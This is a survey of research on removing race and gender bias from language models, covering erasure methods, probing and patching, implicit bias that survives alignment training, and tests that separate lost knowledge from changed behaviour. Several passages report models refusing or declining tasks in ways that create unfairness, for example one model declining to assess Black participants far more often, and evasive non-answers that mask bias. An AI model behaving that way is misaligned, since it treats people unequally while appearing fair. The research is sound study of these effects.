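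### Why the two results differ

The choice of neurons or features is probably part of the explanation, but the two experiments also differ in how much bias they removed. GKnow covers only gender, and Shan and Mueller reduced gender bias by 6.1%. When Veloso and Schütze turned off 10 neurons, the stereotyped answer lost 6.0% of its probability and the factual answer lost only 1.5%. Neither edit did much harm at comparable strength. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but the disagreement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

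Damage also shows up in probabilities before it shows up in accuracy. If the probability a model gives the right answer drops from 95% to 70%, the model still gets the question right. Shan and Mueller counted correct labels for names, while Veloso and Schütze mainly tracked probabilities for a mixture of names, pronouns and words like "sister". A model could therefore become less confident about "sister" and keep nearly all of its accuracy on names.

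Neither experiment protects true statistics about race or gender. For both attributes, Shan and Mueller used an equal split as the reference. If a model labels 92% of dental assistants female, in line with the workforce, its divergence is 0.41 from an equal split and 0 from the real distribution. If it labels half of them female, those divergences are 0 and 0.61 respectively. By Shan and Mueller's measure, a model that lost its knowledge of who does which job would therefore count as less biased. For education they used real labour statistics, so their percentages for race and education measure different kinds of success.

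### An eraser that spares factual gender

An engineer can specify what information the erasure method should keep, instead of checking for damage afterwards. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) did this in *Dual Debiasing* with a method called 2DAMA. They wanted the model to continue "The salesperson laughed because" with "he" and "she" equally often, but still continue "The king laughed because" with "he".

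The method starts from LEACE, the eraser that makes group means equal. Limisiewicz and colleagues build the erasure into the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. If part of a layer multiplies its input $u$ by a matrix $S$, they replace $S$ with $PS$, where $P$ removes the unwanted information from the output.

To find out what is unwanted, they ran prompts about 219 professions without factual gender and prompts about 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They then measured how strongly each direction in the layer varied together with stereotypical gender, $Z_b$, and with factual gender, $Z_f$. A theorem covers the ideal case. If the two signals occupy directions at right angles to each other and are independent given the hidden state $X$, erasing one leaves the other unchanged:

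$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX,Z_b)=0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,Z_f)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_f)$$

Suppose that, in whitened vectors with two coordinates, stereotypical gender varies only with the first. If factual gender varies only with the second, erasing the first coordinate leaves it intact. If factual gender instead has covariance $(0.6,\,0.8)$ with the two coordinates, erasure leaves $(0,\,0.8)$, and part of the factual signal is lost. Limisiewicz and colleagues accept that real models are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. 2DAMA therefore keeps a direction if its link to stereotypes, relative to its link to factual gender, is below a threshold, and erases the rest.

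In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in relatively few directions, while stereotypical gender was spread over many. In each edited layer, 2DAMA spared 12 to 22 directions and erased 304 to 782. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

To see what happened to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave it sentences about other words and subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he". They fitted

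$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

where people had rated each word's stereotypical gender $x_s$ and factual gender $x_f$ from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A good edit makes $a_s$ small and keeps $a_f$ large. The table gives $a_s$ first and $a_f$ second.

| Model | Original | Erasure without protection | 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 and 0.311 | 0.118 and 0.171 | 0.128 and 0.187 |
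| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 and 0.322 | 0.098 and 0.159 | 0.119 and 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 and 0.333 | 0.084 and 0.157 | 0.140 and 0.209 |

2DAMA, which protects factual gender during the edit, kept more of it in all three models than the edit without protection, but it also kept more of the stereotype. In the 13B model, the factual effect was 1.6 times the stereotypical one without protection and 1.7 times with it. In Llama 3, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.5. The protection therefore mostly made the edit milder, and selectivity clearly improved only in the 13B model.

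In the 13B model, the edit also changed the vectors much more than the behaviour. It erased 99% of the stereotype's covariance in 12 layers but only halved the stereotype's effect on pronouns. The edit does not change the earlier layers or any of the attention components, and information can bypass the edited parts.

Removing factual gender information can also make a model less fair. When Limisiewicz and colleagues debiased a translation model, they checked how accurately its Czech translations gave professions the right grammatical gender. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 2.1 to 17.7 points when they erased bias without protecting factual gender. With a version of 2DAMA that spared more directions, the gap was 7.2 points. A translation model that has lost some information about who is a woman may default to masculine forms.

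### Equal shares or real shares

All these methods aim for an even balance between "he" and "she" for a profession. Shrestha and Srinivasan let the developer choose the target. They trained some models towards an equal split for every profession and others towards each profession's real share of women. They computed a model's gender distribution from its probabilities for short sentences that combine a profession with words like "he" or "mother". Training then minimised the KL divergence from the chosen target. They used 225 professions and tested each model on professions left out of this training.

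BERT was easier to move to an equal split than to the real distribution. Its average divergence from an equal split fell by 99.5%, from 0.096 to 0.0004. Its average divergence from the real distribution fell by 67%, from 0.136 to 0.045, with the best compromise between accuracy and language ability. The difference makes sense because an equal split is one rule for every job, whereas the real distribution requires a separate fact about each job.

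The newer Llama models already gave nearly equal splits before any of this training, and those splits were far from the real shares. For the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was 0.0008 from equality and 0.118 from the real shares. The measure may explain part of this. It uses the loss of a whole sentence, and if that loss is an average per word, large preferences look small. In a nine-word sentence, a model that found "she" twice as likely as "he" would get a split of about 52% to 48%.

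Training Llama towards the real shares reduced its divergence from them by 57% on professions outside the training set, whose figures it could not have learned directly from that training. The model may have generalised from similar job titles, but it probably also drew on what it had already learned about who does which job. If so, it already had this knowledge before the training, but its nearly equal splits did not show it.

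Alignment training doesn't reliably achieve either target. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify, and repeated this after each stage of its training. Except in heavily male-dominated jobs, the model made characters female more often than US labour statistics would predict, and each stage increased this tendency. After the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the original model, which would raise a 50% chance to 76%. The text used for the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the change. The original model's occupational stereotypes persisted, so the training seems to have raised the share of women across jobs without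 removing the differences between them.

### Asking for the statistics

A story about a worker shows how a model uses its associations, but not whether it can recall the statistics. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests recall separately by asking models which group has the highest or lowest value on each of 19 US statistics, such as employment rates and life expectancy. The researchers paired these questions with scenarios about individuals, such as a teacher judging which of four pupils is most likely to get good marks, where they wanted the model to favour no group.

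No model can satisfy both aims in its answers to one question. If it picks the statistically correct group with frequency $a$ out of $k$ options, then its diversity, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

$$-\frac{a\log a+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\log k}$$

With two options, a model that is always right has a diversity of 0, and one that is right 90% of the time has a diversity of at most 0.47. But this limit doesn't apply across different questions. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the factual questions about gender correctly and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness in the scenarios about individuals. A model can therefore answer correctly about a statistic on women and men without applying it to each person. On race, GPT-4o answered only 54.6% of the factual questions correctly.

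That separation is not complete. When Huang and colleagues stated the statistics just before a scenario, the answers of all six language models leaned towards those statistics. Asked who was most likely to have some trait, the models chose the gender with the higher rate 66% to 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The experiment also included no debiasing, so it shows that a model can know the statistics and still be neutral, but not that it would keep both the knowledge and the neutrality after being edited.

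Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. One part of their benchmark contains questions about which social groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The right answer is a group for half of the questions and "neither" for the other half. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found none that tested whether a model recognises factual differences like these.

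They then added debiasing instructions, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes, to the prompts of three large models. In nearly every case, the models became worse at recognising real differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were. The effect was larger on questions about values, such as which of two insults does more harm, than on questions of fact.

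Wang and colleagues tested only prompts and did not edit any vectors. The prompts left the weights unchanged, so even a wrong reply to a factual question doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Benchmarks for edited models tend to leave these statistics out. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024) includes a "Differentiation Score", which checks whether a debiased model still knows commonsense facts about groups such as men, women or Christians. But the score uses only facts chosen to be unrelated to the stereotypes being removed. That excludes the share of nurses who are women, which is the kind of fact that debiasing is most likely to damage. None of the experiments described here removed gender from a model's vectors and then asked the model for that share.

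## Whether a model that represents race less behaves more fairly

A model that doesn't represent group differences can lose knowledge, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues thought that a model that represents them and follows rules of conduct would also be fairer. Alignment training can test this idea because it teaches a model such rules, and researchers can compare the model's behaviour and hidden states before and after training.

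### Fair answers, stereotyped associations

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked directly, from implicit bias, which shows up only in indirect tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to eight language models with alignment training. GPT-4 did very well on direct questions. For example, when it was asked which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough and had no information to decide, it correctly declined to pick one in 98% of cases.

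Their indirect test gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "salary", and asks it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. Let $N(s,X)$ be the number of words from category $X$ that the model pairs with name $s$. If $X_a$ contains the words stereotypically linked to name $s_a$, and $X_b$ those linked to $s_b$, the score is

$$\mathrm{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

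If Julia gets six family words and two career words, and Ben gets one family word and five career words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall pattern.

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested showed up. Racial bias was strongest for the word "black", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

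A second test measures bias in decisions by having the model write short profiles of two people and then assign each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time. For instance, it approved of women studying science in 91% of cases and women studying humanities in 100%.

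Bai and colleagues also checked whether embeddings could have revealed these biases. They had no access to GPT-4's own vectors, so they computed a version of WEAT from two other OpenAI embedding models. Its correlation with GPT-4's word associations was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. Both measures were related to GPT-4's decisions, but the word associations predicted them better. The odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point increase in the association score. However, in this analysis GPT-4 generated the word pairs and then made the decision in the same prompt, so the pairs may have influenced the decision.

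*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a response to an earlier version of the study, argued that the findings are unsurprising because alignment training mainly changes how a model responds to prompts like those used in the training, and countless other prompts are possible. Jessica suggests asking how often a test's prompts occur in practice. By that standard, ranking résumés matters much more than writing "black" or "white" after a list of words.

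### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked whether alignment training contributes to implicit bias. They compared Llama 3 70B before alignment training (the base model) and after it. They wrote 9,232 prompts in which the implicit and explicit versions had similar length, wording and content. For example, in an implicit prompt the model had to match "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". In an explicit prompt it had to say how much it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or for good and bad qualities.

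The explicit score is the percentage of biased responses, ideally zero. The implicit score is the percentage of answers that link "black" to the negative word, where 50% means no preference. The researchers also ran the implicit test with prompts that marked the words as colours, and with names like DeShawn and Jake.

| Test | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
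| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, words marked as colours | – | 93.6% |
| Implicit, names | – | 38.5% |

Alignment training almost eliminated explicit bias but greatly increased implicit bias. When names indicated race, however, the aligned model's answers went slightly against the stereotype. Sun and colleagues therefore suspected that the model reads an ambiguous "black" as a colour, and so doesn't apply what it has learned about racial stereotypes.

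Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) give a simpler explanation in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, which is that alignment training teaches a model the unbiased answer while "leaving the biased association intact". That doesn't fully explain the rise from 64.1% to 91.4%, because an association left intact should have stayed about the same.

### Race or colour in the hidden states

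To see how the models interpret "black" and "white", Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. This technique copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Run an implicit prompt and store the hidden states for "black" and "white" at one layer.
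3. Ask the first question again, but replace the placeholder's hidden states with the stored ones, and record the new probabilities.

Repeating this for each of the $L$ layers gives the average change in each probability:

$$\Delta P_{\text{race}}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell}\left(P^{\ell}_{\text{patched}}(\text{race})-P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{race})\right)$$

$\Delta P_{\text{color}}$ is defined in the same way, and the "race blind score" is $\Delta P_{\text{color}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$. If patching raises the probability of "colour" by 0.10 on average and lowers that of "race" by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A negative score means the hidden states shift the answer towards race.

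| Implicit prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| Words marked as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behaved almost exactly like words marked as colours, and the two followed nearly the same pattern from layer to layer (correlation 0.944). Names pushed the answer strongly towards race, so the aligned model can still represent race when the prompt makes it clear. The base model hardly favoured either reading.

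The score measures only which answer the hidden states favour, so a probe might still read race from states that favour "colour". A second method has a model describe its own hidden states in words, so the answer isn't limited to two options. On implicit prompts, the aligned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model.

### Putting race back

If failing to recognise race causes the bias, making race more prominent should reduce it. Sun and colleagues ran the aligned 8B model on the text "Race: black and white" and stored the hidden states for the two colour words. They then replaced the original hidden states in the implicit prompts with these stored ones, in ten consecutive layers. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%.

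The edit worked best in early layers, such as 5 to 14, and had little or no effect after layer 18. By then the model may already have formed an interpretation, and few layers remain to use a new one.

They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that each pair an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" with an answer about race. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Implicit bias fell to 42.4%, slightly below parity. Training only the first 20 layers was enough to achieve this, but training only the last 12 left implicit bias at 58.7%. The first group contains more layers, so position may not explain the whole difference.

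Fine-tuning on the early layers also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, but the share of cases in which the model gave no clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. After fine-tuning on the late layers, that share was 17.4%, so some of the apparent improvement there may come from evasive answers.

The fine-tuning examples taught the model more than a different reading of two words. One example answer explains that White and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of unequal enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on such answers may avoid stereotypes because it learned to talk about discrimination, not just because it recognises race. Inserting hidden states largely avoids this problem, but it also left the model well above 50%.

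Sun and colleagues think that representing race activates safety behaviour learned in alignment training, but they didn't measure that activation. The model in their hidden-state experiments also started at 61.1%, much higher than the 70B model's 8.1%, so it lacked the low explicit bias that the experiments were meant to help explain.

### A view about race, or about colours?

If a model interprets "black" as a colour, its answers may not reflect any view about Black people. English speakers associate black with mourning, night and bad luck, and many revolvers are black. The aligned 70B model's answers were almost the same whether or not the prompt marked the words as colours, and the bias disappeared when names made clear that the prompt was about people. Perhaps alignment training only made the model more consistent about colours, and restoring its representation of race changed how it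 interpreted the question.

Sun and colleagues respond that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for text people will read. But an association that meets this standard doesn't show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse than a White one, which is what matters for fair decisions.

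*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) provides some evidence that ambiguity matters. Apsel and Jones gave the word association test to models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130 and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default, scored 0.413, although these are different models. Gemini and Llama showed no significant change.

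Averaged over the models, reasoning made the least difference for skin tone, tested with words including "dark" and "light". It made the most difference for "Black" and "White" combined with words about guilt. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have too many other meanings, whereas the stereotype about guilt is easy to recognise. Reasoning had no significant effect on associations without social content, such as "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones. These results fit the idea that models correct an association only when they recognise it as a stereotype. But the study measured only outputs, so it can't show what the models represented internally.

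The colour objection doesn't apply to dialect. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite experiments in which several models read the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but they assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs more often and were more likely to convict them. So implicit racial bias doesn't depend on the word "black". These experiments don't show whether the models failed to represent the speakers' race, and the patching experiments covered only one pair of words in one family of models.

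### What recognition sets off

Even if a model recognises that a prompt concerns a social group, its response depends on what alignment training has taught it to do, which may be to refuse. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models on nine kinds of bias, including caste. In their example, a model won't choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar to lead a temple committee. Brahmins are traditionally at the top of the caste hierarchy and Chamars near the bottom. Yet the same model picks "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a person who "was considered pure and sacred".

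Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, conclude that alignment training suppresses bias only where a task looks like a bias test. The refusal rates partly support this, because models were more likely to avoid insulting one group than complimenting another, even though both imply the same ranking. In fill-in-the-blank questions about race, models refused 13.6% of the prompts with negative descriptions and 3.4% of those with positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%.

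The answers themselves fit the conclusion less well. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the explicit decisions but chose the stereotyped option in every decision it made. On sentence completion, a less obvious test, it refused 1.6% of the items and followed the stereotype in 57.4% of the rest. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, roughly 77% of its responses were stereotyped on the obvious test and 56% on the less obvious one, the opposite of what the headline suggests. The sentence about purity is also a poor test of prejudice, because the words "was considered" make it a question about what people believed, and "Brahmin" may be the historically accurate answer.

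Refusing can be unfair. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip and judges which urn it came from. Another participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn, and the model states how reliable it considers the report. A report with a reliability of 0.5 is uninformative. The true reliability is 0.8, at which a report of "red" multiplies the odds of the red urn by about 1.6 if 70% of that urn's chips are red. The researchers vary only the description of the participant.

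With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna set the reliability at exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as White. When it did assess them, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. If $\pi$ is the share of reports it declined to assess and $d$ its average trust in the rest, then overall trust is

$$(1-\pi)\,d+\tfrac12\,\pi$$

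This gives 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for White participants. An audit that left out the declined cases would have found a small advantage for Black participants.

This pattern varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5 never declined, and GPT-5.6 Terra declined White participants more often than Black ones. Wording also affected Luna's explanations, which often mentioned identity when the description was "Black" or the Spanish "afrodescendiente", but never when it was "negro", the usual Spanish translation of "Black".

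Telling the model to ignore the description, the obvious way to ask it to be blind to race, made it decline 63% to 93% of participants in every group. Showing it after each round whether the report had been true, and scoring its estimates accordingly, worked much better. After twelve rounds, the difference in trust between Black and White participants was below 0.02 in four of the five set-ups. The prompt still included the description, but the model could now also judge participants by their record.

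These results count against a simple version of the claim that models behave more fairly when they are aware of race than when they are blind to it. The prompt included the word "Black" and Luna's explanations often mentioned it, but recognising it led the model to ignore what the person said. More reasoning widened the gap in declined reports from 21 to 39 percentage points, although it reduced some models' bias in the word association test.

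Models can also treat everyone the same when they shouldn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models first decide whether group membership mattered in a scenario, then answer the question. In 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompts, models recognised relevant differences best with this prompt.

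They also looked for neurons whose activity changed when they told the model that group membership did or didn't matter. When the models answered normally, the neurons linked to equal treatment were the more active set in over 70% of scenarios for six of the seven models. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy on scenarios that called for equal treatment by 34.9% on average.

The evidence for hidden awareness is weaker than these figures suggest. Half of the scenarios called for equal treatment, but Llama-3-8B labeled group membership as relevant in at least 98.9% of them. The main score counts only scenarios where it is relevant, so a model can raise its score by distinguishing between groups more often. On two of the four benchmarks, giving models the opposite of the correct label hardly changed their decisions.

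### Why removing race helped in hiring

Adding information about race reduced bias in the word association test, while Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by removing it. The two edits change different things. Suppose that a model's hidden states for White and Black candidates are

$$h_{\text{White}}=m+\tfrac12\delta,\qquad h_{\text{Black}}=m-\tfrac12\delta$$

Here $m$ is what they share and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The hiring edit removes most of $\delta$, so the model can no longer easily distinguish the groups, but it leaves $m$ alone. Sun and colleagues' edit mainly changes $m$, from "these words are colours" to "these words are about race", and keeps a difference between the two words. A model could therefore represent that race is at issue without representing which candidate is Black. This picture is simplified, and neither team tested whether their models worked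 this way.

The tasks also differ in what the model can use besides race. A model that ignores race can still judge a résumé by experience and education. When it has to match "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver", it can use only its associations with the words, and if it ignores race, it is left with their associations as colours.

In hiring, Karvonen and Marks's models favoured Black candidates, against the usual stereotype. The aligned Llama 3 70B also leaned slightly against the stereotype when names signalled race. When race is already obvious and the model overcorrects for it, making race more prominent would probably not help, but removing the difference between candidates can help.

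A difference that remains in the hidden states doesn't always affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* derives a direction for expertise by comparing sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences a beginner might say. Moving Gemma-2-2B's hidden states along this direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and moving them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. The study reports that a person's stated race, gender or income shifted the models' expertise scores, even though hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups.

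The evidence for race and gender is uncertain because, according to a figure caption in the same study, those differences were not significant. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a low score didn't necessarily hurt an applicant. The hiring prompts contained little beyond the job and the résumé, so equal hiring rates in this test don't guarantee equal rates in the more realistic settings that Karvonen and Marks used.

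Karvonen and Marks's success with removal in hiring is similarly limited, because their models decided on one candidate at a time, the format in which Bai and colleagues found less bias. The hiring experiments don't show whether removal would also stop a model from giving the executive job to a White candidate and the secretarial job to a Black one when it considers both together.

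## Tests that tell a change in knowledge from a change in action

Suppose a company edits a language model so that it now invites equal shares of women and men to interviews. The edit may have removed information about gender from the model, or the model may still contain that information but no longer use it in hiring. The interview rates would look the same either way. To distinguish the two, a researcher must test the model on factual questions as well as hiring decisions, then check whether any information that seems to be missing can be recovered.

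### Asking for a fact and a decision

The test starts with pairs of questions that involve the same information about a group. One question asks whether women or men are overrepresented among dental assistants, which can be checked against labour statistics. The other presents two applications for a dental assistant's job that differ only in the applicant's name, and asks whom to interview. The model should use information about gender to answer the first question but not the second. The researcher asks the model both questions before the edit and again after it.

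This design relies on a distinction from Wang and colleagues, who call a question descriptive if facts settle it and normative if the answer depends on a value. Their third category, correlation, covers prompts that could be read either way, such as "The woman worked as…". If a model completes that sentence differently after debiasing, we can't tell whether it lost knowledge or behaves better. Of the 40 benchmark components they classified, 23 fell into this third category.

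Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group, and $W$ the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \mathrm{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+W}$$

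A model that always answers "neither" gets a DiffAware score of 0. One that always names a group, and names the correct one whenever there is one, gets a perfect DiffAware score but only 0.5 for CtxtAware. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on DiffAware or CtxtAware. Prompting models to recognise group differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions and generally lowered CtxtAware. The prompts apparently made the models more likely to name a group but no better at judging when to do so.

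The type of error also matters in a test of knowledge. A model that has lost information about who does which job should often name the wrong group, while one that has become cautious should mostly answer "neither".

The factual and normative questions in this benchmark are not matched pairs. The factual questions about who is overrepresented in a job have normative counterparts about whether to raise a group's representation. The right answer to these is "neither" only for jobs in which neither group is especially underrepresented, so a model never has to know about a difference and ignore it.

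Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, come closer. They wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group. For each scenario they asked six models who was likely to be chosen and who should be chosen. Their main score is the share of decisions that treat the two people equally minus the share of predictions that do:

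$$\mathrm{NDS}=\frac{E_{\text{decision}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}-\frac{E_{\text{prediction}}}{N_{\text{prediction}}}$$

Here $E$ is the number of equal answers and $N$ is the total number of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 0.55, because it gave equal answers in 79% of its decisions but only about 24% of its predictions. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14. When the two people differed by race, it predicted different outcomes in only about 2% of scenarios. GPT-5.5 may still encode information about discrimination that its predictions don't reflect.

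The score also depends heavily on details of the prompt. In a simplified version, removing one word, such as "should" or "likely", shifted a model's average by up to 0.46. In 255 scenarios, the decision prompt told the model to select one person, so it could treat them equally only by disobeying. When forced to choose, all six models favoured whoever was listed first. The main experiment always listed the privileged person first, which accounts for most of Sonnet's apparent preference for privileged candidates.

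Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a net score. Qwen3-32B scored 0.06 over all scenarios, although it switched between equal and unequal treatment in 36% of them. It must have switched in the intended direction in about 21% of scenarios and in the opposite direction in 15%.

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by asking for facts with known answers, allowing "both" or "neither", showing every pair in both orders and trying several wordings. It also helps to ask about unrelated facts, to check for general damage, and to include applicants with different qualifications, to check whether the model still judges merit. Without varied qualifications, a model that rejects everyone looks perfectly fair, as happened when Nguyen and Tan deleted a race subspace.

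The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as a fair decision. Bhargava and colleagues define it as equal treatment but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may want a model to favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal.

### Looking for what remains

Matched questions can show that a model's outputs changed, but not what happened to the information behind them. To test that, researchers train new probes on the edited model, since an old probe may fail only because the edit moved the information to other coordinates. Control tasks or description length help show how much of a probe's success comes from the vectors rather than from the probe's own training. Even with these checks, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use or miss information that is still there.

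The probe also has to test for the right information. An applicant's gender is different from the share of women in an occupation, and answering the factual question about dental assistants requires only the second. An edit could hide every applicant's gender and leave the model's knowledge of occupations intact, so the researcher needs a separate probe for each kind of information.

Next comes retraining. The researcher trains a new last layer, or fine-tunes the whole model briefly, and does the same to the original model for comparison. If $g$ is the gap between women and men, the share of the improvement that disappears is

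$$R=\frac{g_{\text{edited, retrained}}-g_{\text{edited}}}{g_{\text{original, retrained}}-g_{\text{edited}}}$$

$R$ is 0.64 for the total gap in the subsampled model of Orgad and colleagues. But they retrained on unbalanced data, which can teach a model a bias as well as uncover one, so this $R$ mainly shows what the next developer would probably get from similar retraining. To find out what the model has retained, the researcher should fine-tune it on material that contains neither the facts nor the bias. Anything that returns must have been in the model already. If nothing returns, that is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because more training might still bring it back.

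The researcher can also remove the group direction from the original model and restore it in the edited one. To restore it, they run the same prompt through both models and copy the component along that direction from the original's hidden states into the edited model's, a form of activation patching. If the old gap returns, and copying a random direction doesn't bring it back, the later layers can still use the information. This result doesn't prove that the direction is the only way gender affects decisions. The test also works only if the edit left the rest of the model similar enough for the copied values to mean the same thing.

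Finally, the researcher tests the edited model on tasks and prompts that weren't used to design the edit. A résumé can indicate gender through a women's college instead of a name, or the model can assign two people to two jobs instead of judging one person at a time. Each format needs its own baseline. Shan and Mueller found that unedited Gemma-2-9B matched names with races correctly 94.9% of the time when it wrote the race after the name, but 88.2% when it wrote the race first. If a researcher used the first format before an edit and the second after it, this difference would look like a loss of knowledge. Good results on new prompts make an edit more trustworthy, but no set of prompts covers everything users will ask.

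### Reading the results together

| Factual questions | Decisions | Further tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct | Fairer | Bias does not return | Action changed |
| Worse | As biased as before | Facts do not return | Knowledge lost |
| Worse | Fairer | Neither returns | Both |
| Still correct | As biased as before | No change to recover | Neither |
| Worse | Either result | Facts return | Knowledge hidden and recoverable |
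| Either result | Fairer | Bias returns | Bias hidden and recoverable |

If a probe fails after the edit but the model's answers and decisions stay the same, the edit probably removed information the model was not using for these questions, or only one of several copies. The conclusion that information is lost is always provisional, because it rests on failed attempts to recover it.

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer changes a model's weights to remove a gender direction. A researcher then tests the model on 100 occupations in which women or men are clearly overrepresented, 100 balanced occupations, and 2,000 job applications that each appear once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

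| Measure | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Edited, direction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unbalanced occupations | 92% | 34% | 85% | 89% |
| Correct, balanced occupations | 88% | 90% | 87% | 88% |
| Correct, unrelated facts | 85% | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Gap in interview rates (points) | 12 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

The edited model seems to have kept some of the knowledge, although the first two columns suggest that the edit removed both the knowledge and the bias. When the model names a gender, it is right 34 times out of 38, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing. Its overall accuracy is only 34%, which is what guessing among "women", "men" and "neither" would give, because 62 of its 66 wrong answers are "neither". The other four name the wrong gender.

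The researcher then fine-tunes both models on customer-service conversations that mention neither gender nor recruitment. The original model's gap stays at 12 points, while the edited model's gap rises to 10, so $R$ is (10 − 3)/(12 − 3), or 0.78. Most of the factual answers return too, although the conversations could not have taught them. Restoring the direction has much the same effect, while a random direction changes almost nothing, so the edit had hidden both the facts and the bias.

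A company that uses the edited model as it is would still interview women and men more equally and get worse answers about occupations. If we assume the women's and men's applications are independent, the standard error of each gap is at most about 1.6 points with samples of this size. The fall from 12 points to 3 is therefore far too large to be chance, but the remaining 3-point gap might be.

### What the main studies tested

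In this table a dash means that the study did not run the test on its debiased vectors or model.

| Study | Facts about groups | Behaviour | New probe | Retraining | New tasks or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Word meaning | – | – | – | – |
| Gonen and Goldberg | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Belrose and colleagues | – | Occupation predictions | Linear | Yes | – |
| Orgad and colleagues | – | Occupation predictions, coreference | Yes | Yes | – |
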